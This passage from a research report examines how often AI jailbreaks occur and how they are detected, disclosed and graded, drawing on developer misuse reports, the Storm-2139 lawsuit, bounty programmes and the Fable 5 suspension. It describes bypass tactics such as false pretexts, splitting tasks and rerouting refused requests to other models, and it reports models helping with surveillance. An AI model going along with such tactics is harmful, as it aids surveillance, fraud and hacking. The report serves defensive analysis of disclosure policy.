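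Low visible prices therefore don't show how common valuable private jailbreaks are, or whether they exist at all. People who have one can usually gain more by using it or selling it to someone they trust than by advertising it, and in either case no advertisement shows its price. But the open market could look much the same if there were no such jailbreaks.

### Would an expensive private trade leave traces?

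If there is a secret trade in expensive jailbreaks, an arrest, a leak or a broker's public offer should sometimes expose it. Poison Claude accidentally exposed its user count, and Pogorelec reports that a 2026 breach of WormGPT revealed the email addresses, payment data and subscription tiers of roughly 19,000 users. Neither leak is reported to have revealed an expensive private jailbreak.

But these services kept records of hundreds or thousands of customers, whereas a private sale may involve only two people. If each has a 5% chance of exposing it, as in the earlier examples, there is a 60% chance that five such sales all stay secret. With 100 separate sales, at least one would almost certainly be exposed. The lack of known cases is therefore good evidence against a large private market, but weak evidence against a handful of deals. Even an arrest might not reveal much about such deals,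 because police could easily overlook a valuable jailbreak among the text files on a seized computer.

A member of a vetted forum wanted to buy a Claude jailbreak, which is some evidence of private demand. Software exploit brokers publicly advertise what they will pay for zero-days, but it is unclear whether any has made a similar offer for jailbreaks.

A broker might have good reasons not to publicly offer to buy jailbreaks. The developer of a hosted model can block a jailbreak for every user at once, so an expensive purchase could suddenly become worthless. A broker with a government customer could also privately approach the people who find jailbreaks.

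A public offer would be useful evidence because it would come close to Schechter's test. If a broker offered $100,000 for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and bought one that worked, the cost to break the model would be no more than that. If nobody claimed the offer for a year, Fable 5 would look considerably safer, although someone who could make more than $100,000 from a jailbreak would not have sold it to the broker.

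## Developers' records of misuse and court cases

The developer of a hosted model can see what people ask the model to do, which forum researchers and undercover buyers can't. The developer can therefore discover a jailbreak when someone uses it, even if that person has never mentioned it to anyone, but may not notice it among millions of other conversations.

### From a blocked request to a ban

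Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the fullest account of how a developer catches someone misusing its models. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, which a military research institute was going to carry out, aimed to change how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades the immune system. Although the request had already been blocked, the combination of this research and a military institute worried Anthropic enough to investigate who had sent it.

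The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks relaying the traffic, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic also told governments and the other AI companies affected.

When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead, so it didn't need a jailbreak. After the ban, the developer extended this system and added a test that failed if a forbidden biology request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had presented the system as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

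Other investigations start with suspicious accounts or a tip. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that share infrastructure. It also found a propaganda operation in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender.

Banning a user leaves the jailbreak working for anyone else who has it, so the developer also has to fix the weakness. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who told Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that he was an authorised security tester. He may have attacked 17 or more organisations in a month. Anthropic banned his accounts, shared technical details with partners and began building a classifier for that kind of activity, which makes sense because the next extortionist can easily invent a different cover story.

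Publishing an account of misuse is a developer's last step, if it happens at all. Anthropic published its account of the blocked chikungunya request four months after the request, and withheld the names of the countries and institutions. Anthropic often reports what a user achieved without revealing the exact wording that worked, so the jailbreak itself remains confidential even though the public learns that someone got past the safeguards.

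### The chance of being noticed

A jailbreak that fools the classifiers doesn't set them off, so the developer may be more likely to notice the failed attempts that came before it. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its reasoning. Developers hide this reasoning because competitors can use it to train their own models. Most of the attempts failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a much larger campaign.

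This is unusually direct evidence that an organisation searched for ways past a developer's protections and kept the results to itself. The protection was meant to prevent copying rather than harmful answers, so the techniques weren't jailbreaks in the usual sense. But someone looking for a jailbreak could search the same way, and would leave a similar trail unless they spread the attempts over many accounts or practised on another model.

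The risk of exposure also grows with use. Nobody outside the companies knows the true rate, but if each use of a jailbreak had an independent 1% chance of leading to its discovery, the jailbreak would have an 82% chance of surviving 20 uses and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. If the risk were only 0.1% per use, its chance of surviving 500 uses would be 61%. A careful person who needs a few answers may therefore never be caught, while a business that sends thousands of requests probably will be.

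Published cases suggest that misuse can continue for weeks or months. One activist hacker used stolen API keys to attack European political parties for a month. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to copy Claude's reasoning. These are only the cases Anthropic caught, and those it missed may have lasted longer.

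### How often the cases involve a jailbreak

In its September report, Anthropic covers 44 cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and doesn't call any of them a jailbreak. The table sorts them by how users dealt with Claude's safeguards. The sorting is approximate because some cases fit more than one row and Anthropic gives little detail about others.

| What the users did | Cases |
|---|---|
| No method of getting past the model's safeguards described | 26 |
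| Hid their purpose or split the work into harmless-looking pieces | 6 |
| Reworded requests after Claude refused or objected | 3 |
| Turned to a weaker or more permissive model | 2 |
| Tried to copy Claude's abilities, or bought or collected its answers for that purpose | 7 |

Excluding the seven copying cases, 37 remain, and in nine of these the user hid the purpose, split up the work or reworded a request. These nine could count as narrow jailbreaks, since the users got at least some help that Claude would probably have refused if their aims had been clear. None of them resembles a universal jailbreak. In a typical case, Claude refused a Chinese police academic's request for a report on suppressing unrest, but when he tried again, it gave him guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

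The 26 cases in the first row include a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it, and a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These cases are more worrying in one respect, because Claude may have helped without a jailbreak. If so, the scarcity of jailbreaks in the report is weak evidence of how well Claude's safeguards worked, since people don't need to bypass safeguards that aren't stopping them.

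These cases also show the limits of forum research. Anthropic found people using AI to look for new vulnerabilities and improve malware, although Hughes and colleagues had seen no credible account of either on the forums. The lack of credible accounts there didn't rule out such use, at least among the government hackers and closed groups that their study left out.

Anthropic found no misuse of Claude Fable or the related Mythos models except in one copying case. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months covered, because it came out in June and was suspended for nearly three weeks. Employees of Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Strong safeguards on one model can move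 misuse to another without anyone finding a jailbreak for either.

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's recent reports mostly concern propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that asked ChatGPT for social media comments, cartoons and help with work reports. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying. When one group asked it to design a system for monitoring people's posts, it gave only general advice on storing and managing data. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) concerns people who used ChatGPT to promote a supposed think tank. OpenAI doesn't mention a jailbreak in any of these three operations, and people seldom need one to produce political comments, because a single comment looks harmless.

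OpenAI has also banned accounts over scams. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes romance fraud and fake investments run from Poipet, Cambodia. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed Russian and Iranian campaigns. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian campaign used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

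The clearest attempt to defeat a protection was another copying campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking into any system. OpenAI found activity from as early as the first week of July 2026 and announced the disruption on 30 September. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 accounts were involved.

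In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described a hacker linked to China who used a false pretext to get help from Gemini. Gemini refused at first, but gave useful answers after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a kind of hacking competition. This is a narrow jailbreak, and it is difficult to fix because students and professionals who are really practising for such contests ask similar questions.

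Microsoft often sees an attack from the victim's side. In July 2026 it published an analysis of how attackers were stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Two months later Anthropic linked the same method to the Russian espionage group. Anthropic had records of the group's activity, so it could also describe how the group had used Claude.

### A check from outside

Outsiders usually can't verify what developers say about their users. When Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, independent researchers disputed the report because the company had published no technical evidence for checking it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) is therefore a useful comparison. The security company's report describes three criminal operations that other researchers had documented, in two cases using material from the attackers'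 own servers.

Two of the three operations involved a jailbreak. In the first, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Claude refused his early requests, so he changed tactics and found a method that carried over between sessions. The recovered files contain 1,088 of his prompts, which led to 5,317 commands by the AI. In the second, a phishing service called EvilTokens had a built-in jailbreak that customers could use without seeing it. The third operation, Bissa Scanner, compromised more than 900 targets with some help from Claude, but the researchers documented no jailbreak.

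These three cases support the idea that serious criminals use jailbreaks only when they need them, but they are too few to establish a rate, and Check Point had presumably picked them because they were interesting. Check Point also points out that all the operations in its digest came to light through the attackers' own mistakes or the AI companies' monitoring. The victims' defences didn't reveal that AI was involved. An attacker who makes no mistakes and avoids the companies' monitoring may never appear in a report.

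Anthropic says its cases are "the most notable and novel" rather than typical. In biology, for example, it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science, but its report describes only five biology cases. This selection could make jailbreaks look more or less common than they are. Anthropic might include a new jailbreak because it is notable, or leave it out because it could embarrass the company or help other attackers. The report does include some embarrassing failures, such as a Chinese surveillance case in which Claude complied over many sessions. Even so, nobody can use the 44 cases to estimate what share of all misuse depends on jailbreaks.

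Developers also have their own interests. Anthropic names seven Chinese competitors in its section on copying, and OpenAI's June report is partly about a campaign against OpenAI. These interests may affect which investigations get the most attention, but they don't make the findings false.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A lawsuit can reveal more than a threat report, because the company has to set out its evidence to a court. In July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' stolen API keys to make images that broke its rules. The keys gave access to Azure OpenAI, a service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models.

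In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. According to the complaint, which became public in January 2025, they had built a tool that let people create images with stolen keys and get around the content filters. They also sold access to others and gave them instructions, running a jailbreak-as-a-service at the expense of Microsoft's customers.

The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the business. Members of the group then speculated online about who the defendants were and published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Some wrote to the lawyers, blaming other members.

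In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It called the network Storm-2139 and divided its members into those who created the tools, those who adapted and sold them, and customers, who often made sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft had also identified two members in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

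The case shows how a jailbreak can leak even when its sellers are careful. Microsoft discovered it by investigating misuse of its own service, and the seizure prompted members to give each other away. But the stolen keys made the group easier to catch and probably easier to sue. Microsoft accused it of computer fraud, among other things. Someone who quietly used a jailbreak on an account they had paid for would leave fewer clues, and the developer might have little reason to sue when it could ban the account.

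### What developers can't see

Developers don't receive requests sent to models that people run on their own computers. An independent consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform runs entirely on local models, so Anthropic could ban its builder but couldn't shut it down or see how the intelligence service uses it. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises open-weight models run locally.

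A criminal can also divide the work among models. EvilTokens used an OpenAI model only to translate stolen emails, a task that looks innocent. It wrote the fraudulent emails with Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on the servers of another company, Groq. EvilTokens used the jailbreak on Llama, so OpenAI could have examined everything it received from EvilTokens without finding it. Meta wouldn't have received the Llama requests because they went to Groq.

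Stolen keys hide who is asking, and the activist hacker rotated between several so that his traffic blended in with the owners'.

Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had secretly sent Claude almost 300,000 of its customers' requests in ten days. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought he was using Moonshot's own model when he uploaded surveillance footage of one person. An American company can therefore end up with records of someone who chose a Chinese service to avoid American monitoring, including any jailbreak they try.

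Misuse that looks ordinary is harder to deal with because the AI developer can't tell from the request what it is for. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas that talked to at least 25,000 real dating-app users in two weeks. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for any role-playing chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance software, but the safeguards were less reliable when he broke the work into smaller tasks.

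The same problem arises in biology, where one scientist used Claude to design molecules based on animal venoms that could have become painkillers or incapacitating weapons. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through, as intended, because it is meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably judge an expert's intentions, and that only users the company has vetted should have access to the most advanced biological abilities.

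### Keeping requests for 30 days

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. Classifiers may still be able to block a request as it arrives, but nobody can read it later. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service to hide its customers' work. The request that exposed the platform would normally have gone through that service, so Anthropic may have seen it only because someone sent it another way. After the bans, the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners that stored nothing.

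Anthropic responded by requiring 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says this lets it "research and mitigate jailbreaks", but admits that the change has "real costs for us with customers". Some customers presumably have confidential information they don't want anyone else to store, and they can switch to a competitor with no such rule.

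Stored requests let a developer investigate a jailbreak it missed at first. If Anthropic finds a suspicious account on the 20th day, it can read the account's requests from the beginning, work out what got past the safeguards and search for other people using the same method. Otherwise, it might have to ban the account without learning what the jailbreak was.

Thirty days is shorter than some of the published cases. The break-ins at the Mexican agencies lasted about seven weeks, and the attacker got past Claude's refusals near the start. If a similar attack using Fable 5 went unnoticed until the end, the records of the first refusals and the first success would already be gone, unless a classifier had flagged them. Later requests might still reveal the method if the attacker kept using it. But if someone used a jailbreak once, got the answer he wanted and drew no attention for a month, investigators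 would have no record of the exchange.

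## Reports to developers and findings kept confidential

Reporting a jailbreak to the developer helps make the model safer but may add nothing to the public record. Developers that pay for jailbreaks require the finder to keep them confidential, even after a fix.

### Where a finder can go

In August 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders a concrete way to report a jailbreak, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

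Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. An earlier round offered up to $15,000. Researchers must apply, and those accepted get free access to a model for testing and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they may not reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even one that no longer works. OpenAI's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks has similar terms, and its NDA covers every prompt, answer and finding.

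Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently. Since the summer of 2026, anyone has been able to report one for Fable 5 without signing an NDA. The finder may publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may report it to other developers whose models it affects. But Anthropic doesn't pay for reports made this way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the process is more open because of outside pressure, as it followed the government's action against Fable 5, rather than because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous.

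Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products, which let users complain about an answer but not explain the method that produced it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Such a jailbreak is hard to classify as confidential or unreported, because the company received the email but perhaps nobody read it.

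A finder can also sell a jailbreak to a broker such as Mozilla's 0DIN, which pays according to the jailbreak's severity and impact. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* requires a submission to score at least 70% on its tests to qualify. 0DIN turns some of the jailbreaks it buys into tests for other researchers' software and for its own commercial scanner, so part of its collection is shared outside 0DIN.

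Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models in cooperation with developers. The institutes pay their staff to look for jailbreaks whether or not they find any, so staff don't have to choose between claiming a bounty and keeping a jailbreak for private use. The institute and the developer choose which findings to release to the public.

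### Is the reward high enough?

In an earlier example, a fraudster could make $3,000 by keeping a jailbreak to himself for six months. Reporting it would pay better if he had even a one-in-ten chance of earning $35,000, but that reward is for jailbreaks that get answers about biological weapons, and his probably helps with phishing emails. Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks is also unpaid. The jailbreaks that criminals can most easily turn into money therefore earn no reward.

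A bounty exists for biological jailbreaks, but the people most likely to misuse one may not care about $35,000. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A bounty is unlikely to persuade those members to report a jailbreak they find. Bounties probably work mainly by paying people who would never have misused a jailbreak to spend time looking for one.

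Reporting a jailbreak to Anthropic may not pay well. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 below an estimated cost of $14,000. A researcher who spent that much would need at least a 40% chance of the top reward to break even. Free access to the model lowers the cost, but Anthropic grades submissions against an internal rubric, so researchers can't easily predict what a finding will earn.

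The opposite problem arises with models that are easier to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, and neither developer pays for jailbreaks. If they matched Anthropic's top reward, finders could earn more than a hundred times their costs. Gleave's research found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, and a hundred rewards of $35,000 would cost $3.5 million. A developer whose model has that many jailbreaks has a financial reason to fix the easy ones before offering a bounty.

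Schechter proposed treating an unclaimed reward as evidence of how expensive a system is to break. Anthropic's programme could supply this kind of evidence, but participants can't disclose whether anyone has claimed the reward. Only Anthropic can, and announcing a successful claim would be embarrassing. An outsider can therefore learn much less from a year without a published claim than from a year known to have had no claims.

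### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the US government about the planned release several times and that the government didn't object.

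The first public claim of a jailbreak came almost immediately, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what they said were Fable 5's answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 hadn't written some of these answers and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It said that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past those safeguards to produce seriously dangerous material.

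This dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Trained refusal is one of the model's safeguards, so someone who gets around it has bypassed a safeguard, even if the classifiers still work. Anthropic reserved the word for methods that defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with serious harm. The security writer Bruce Schneier took a simpler view in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), writing that the restriction against creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

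Only Anthropic can check the facts behind the rest of the dispute. Its records should show which model wrote each answer, but it hasn't shared them with outsiders. Pliny also released the model's supposed system prompt. Anthropic doesn't treat such leaks as a security risk and publishes system prompts itself, which makes the similar claim on a Russian-language forum less impressive.

0DIN had evidence that received less publicity. It tests each new model against its whole catalogue of jailbreaks, and Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The same catalogue had produced 91 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The decline suggests that Anthropic's safeguards had improved a lot, though the suspension cut the Fable 5 test short. Hall doesn't say how serious the 11 were or whether Anthropic knew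 of them. They could all be minor, in which case they don't contradict Anthropic. 0DIN sells a scanner for old jailbreaks that still work, so it benefits when people worry about them.

Hall blames Pliny's post for the government's action. Anthropic and the news coverage instead attribute it to a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to Anthropic's models.

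### From Amazon to the White House

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about the report. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Kahn (2026) adds in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with the White House by phone. It remains unclear why Amazon was testing Fable 5's safeguards or when it first told Anthropic.

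Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that around 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The export control order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5.

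The letter didn't specify the government's concern either. Anthropic said that evening that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak and had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. It disputed the severity of the flaw without being certain which flaw the government meant.

### How serious was it?

Anthropic had already shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security. According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

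Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but would repair it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and check the fix. She also thought the behaviour couldn't "meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defence.

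Anthropic later wrote that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. This may be a worse-sounding description of the script for testing a repair, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent, but outsiders can't tell without the report.

The government has given its side mostly through unnamed officials. One told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos, the model underneath Fable 5. That argument concerns what a jailbreak might unlock, whereas Anthropic tested what this one did unlock and found that weaker models could do the same. Both could be right if Amazon's method was harmless but suggested that a more dangerous one was within reach. The government has published no evidence of this.

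A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Kahn cites an Axios report that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", may have inflamed the dispute.

Moussouris has a stake in a field that depends on finding and reporting bugs, but she said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes. About 100 security professionals supported her in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They argued that many other models could review code in the same way. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report, so their letter can't confirm her description of what Amazon found, though it is good evidence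 of how useful the models were to defenders.

### The fix and the return

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. If Moussouris meant that nobody could block the behaviour, she was wrong. But the classifier's extra false alarms support her warning that blocking the behaviour would make the model less useful to defenders.

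The fix probably did little to stop attackers. When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, and its tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. Sending requests there makes sense if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said, but then the new classifier mainly helped satisfy the government.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

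At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and a chance to test the new safeguards. It also set up round-the-clock monitoring of its main channels for jailbreak reports. More officials will know about serious flaws, but none of these measures requires Anthropic to tell the public about a jailbreak.

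### Grading jailbreaks

The dispute might have been shorter if the two sides had agreed beforehand on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

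Graders add up a jailbreak's scores on the draft's four criteria: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability (how easily an attacker could obtain the technique). The top score of 4 for capability gain means expert-level output, or significant help to experts, with severe consequences if misused. A technique scores zero for breadth if it works on only one vulnerability.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Amazon's technique would presumably score at or near CJS-0 if weaker models can do everything it unlocked. The scale wouldn't have settled the argument over Fable 5 without an agreed comparison between models, but both sides would have known from it which comparison to make.

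A technique that few people know gets a lower total than an otherwise identical public one, and might drop a level as a result. Suppose 1,000 people use a public jailbreak for a week before the developer blocks it, while five people use a secret one for a year. The public one gets 7,000 person-days of use and the secret one 1,825. If all the users are equally dangerous, the public jailbreak deserves the more urgent response. But the secret one is worse if each of its users does more than about four times as much harm per day as each user of the public one. People who spend months finding a jailbreak and then hide it may well be that much more dangerous than people who copy one from social media.

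The low score for a jailbreak reported by a trusted researcher rests on the assumption that nobody else has found it. That may be a safe assumption for a technique that took one team months to find, but a rival team could have done the same work and said nothing. If each of ten capable groups had a 5% chance of having found it already, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one had.

Graders can raise a jailbreak's score at their discretion, which partly addresses the low scores that secret jailbreaks receive. They can do so, for instance, if a jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software or if nobody can fix it soon. The list of reasons is open-ended, so they could also raise the score on evidence that a criminal already has the technique. Without such evidence, a secret jailbreak would keep its low score. Anthropic separately says it will respond immediately to the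 most severe jailbreaks, such as one an attacker is using against power grids or banks.

0DIN's rival scale doesn't have this problem because it doesn't measure how many people know a technique. It scores a jailbreak out of ten, with 40% of the weight on how many developers and models the jailbreak affects, 30% on how flexible it is across subjects and 30% on how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak that worked only on Fable 5 would lose most of the marks for breadth, so it could score little more than six even if it unlocked everything, though a criminal might value it above all the others.

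Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for ordinary software flaws. A CVSS base score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, and a US federal directive has replaced it as the basis for what agencies must fix first. Security teams often combine CVSS with a second score that uses data on real attacks to predict the chance of exploitation within 30 days. A similar prediction for jailbreaks would need usage records that mostly belong to AI developers, and would be least reliable for jailbreaks that have gone unnoticed.

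The same article warns that people may not trust a scale run by the companies whose models it grades, and suggests having an independent body run it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. Its author helped found OWASP's scoring project, so he isn't neutral about who should run the scale. In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another scale. This one also considers a jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The proposal may produce one standard for the industry, but the companies would still be in charge of writing it.

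### What official testers reveal

Government testers could check what developers say, but outsiders often learn of the testers' work from the developers, who are unlikely to volunteer the less flattering findings. Anthropic, for example, reported that the UK institute had taken part in testing Fable 5 and that CAISI had found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

Such statements can also become exaggerated as people repeat them. Resilient Cyber says that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure for the new classifier. In its post, Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were strong.

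The UK institute publishes some results. In 2024 it reported safety tests of five language models but withheld their names. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) criticized this and added that outsiders couldn't corroborate the tests that private evaluators ran for Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Anonymous results show that safeguards are weak in general, but customers can't tell from them which product to avoid. More recently, the institute has published results of hacking tests for named models, and it found that Mythos was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. An ability score is easier to publish than a way to get past a model's safeguards, because the score gives attackers no instructions.

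*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, shows that a tester can publish results for named models without publishing the attacks. Gray Swan releases every score but keeps its test questions private. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, at least one in a series of 50 would succeed against GPT-6.2 Astra about half the time. Attempts probably aren't independent, and Gray Swan's attacks may be weaker than the best secret ones. Buyers can still use the scores to compare the two models, and attackers learn little from them except which model to try first.

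### Secrecy with a time limit

There is a strong case for keeping a working jailbreak confidential. If a researcher posts one for biological weapons on social media, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want much more openness, would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret.

The case for confidentiality is weaker after a fix. Publishing the jailbreak still carries some risk, since a reworded version may work, as it did with the old ChatGPT prompts that Shen and colleagues tested, or the original may work on another company's model. But the risk to another company's model is also a reason to tell that company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the bounty NDAs don't clearly allow this, so a finder who reports a jailbreak to one developer may be unable to warn the next. Other models then stay exposed while the NDA protects the first developer's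 reputation.

Permanent secrecy may also deter people from reporting jailbreaks. Discussing OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, one Hacker News user wrote that the work was within their interests but that the NDA was "a lot to ask". Someone who refuses to sign can publish the jailbreak, which gives attackers a chance to use it, or keep it private, which leaves the developer unaware of it. Developers may themselves want to avoid reports, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence.

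In ordinary software, the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and waits, often for a few months, before publishing. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports, passed them to every affected company and published advisories after a fix. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, with standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a way to share reports among all affected developers.

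Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house for jailbreak reports. It would grade each report on a common scale and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. When the embargo ended, it would pay the finder, let them take public credit, and publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how serious they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center.

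A time limit only works if the developer can fix the jailbreak in time. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic had a classifier ready in less than three weeks, which supports them on speed. But the classifier also raised false alarms, which supports Google's point that it is harder to make a good fix than a fast one.

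A clearing house would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it an obvious target for thieves and spies. It would also have to trust governments, some of which stockpile software exploits for their own use. Publishing only statistics would avoid giving the jailbreaks to the public, but someone who broke in could still steal them.

It could also apply capture–recapture to everything that several independent teams had found in the same model, which no outsider can do now. The method's other weaknesses would remain, but the estimate would no longer depend on which findings each company allowed people to publish.

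## Secret software exploits as a comparison

The trade in secret software exploits is much older than the trade in jailbreaks, and researchers have measured parts of it. They have measured how long attackers used flaws before the public learned of them, studied one firm's private stock of exploits, and counted how often two people find the same flaw. Nobody has comparable figures for jailbreaks. The software figures can partly substitute for them, but only where the two kinds of flaw are similar.

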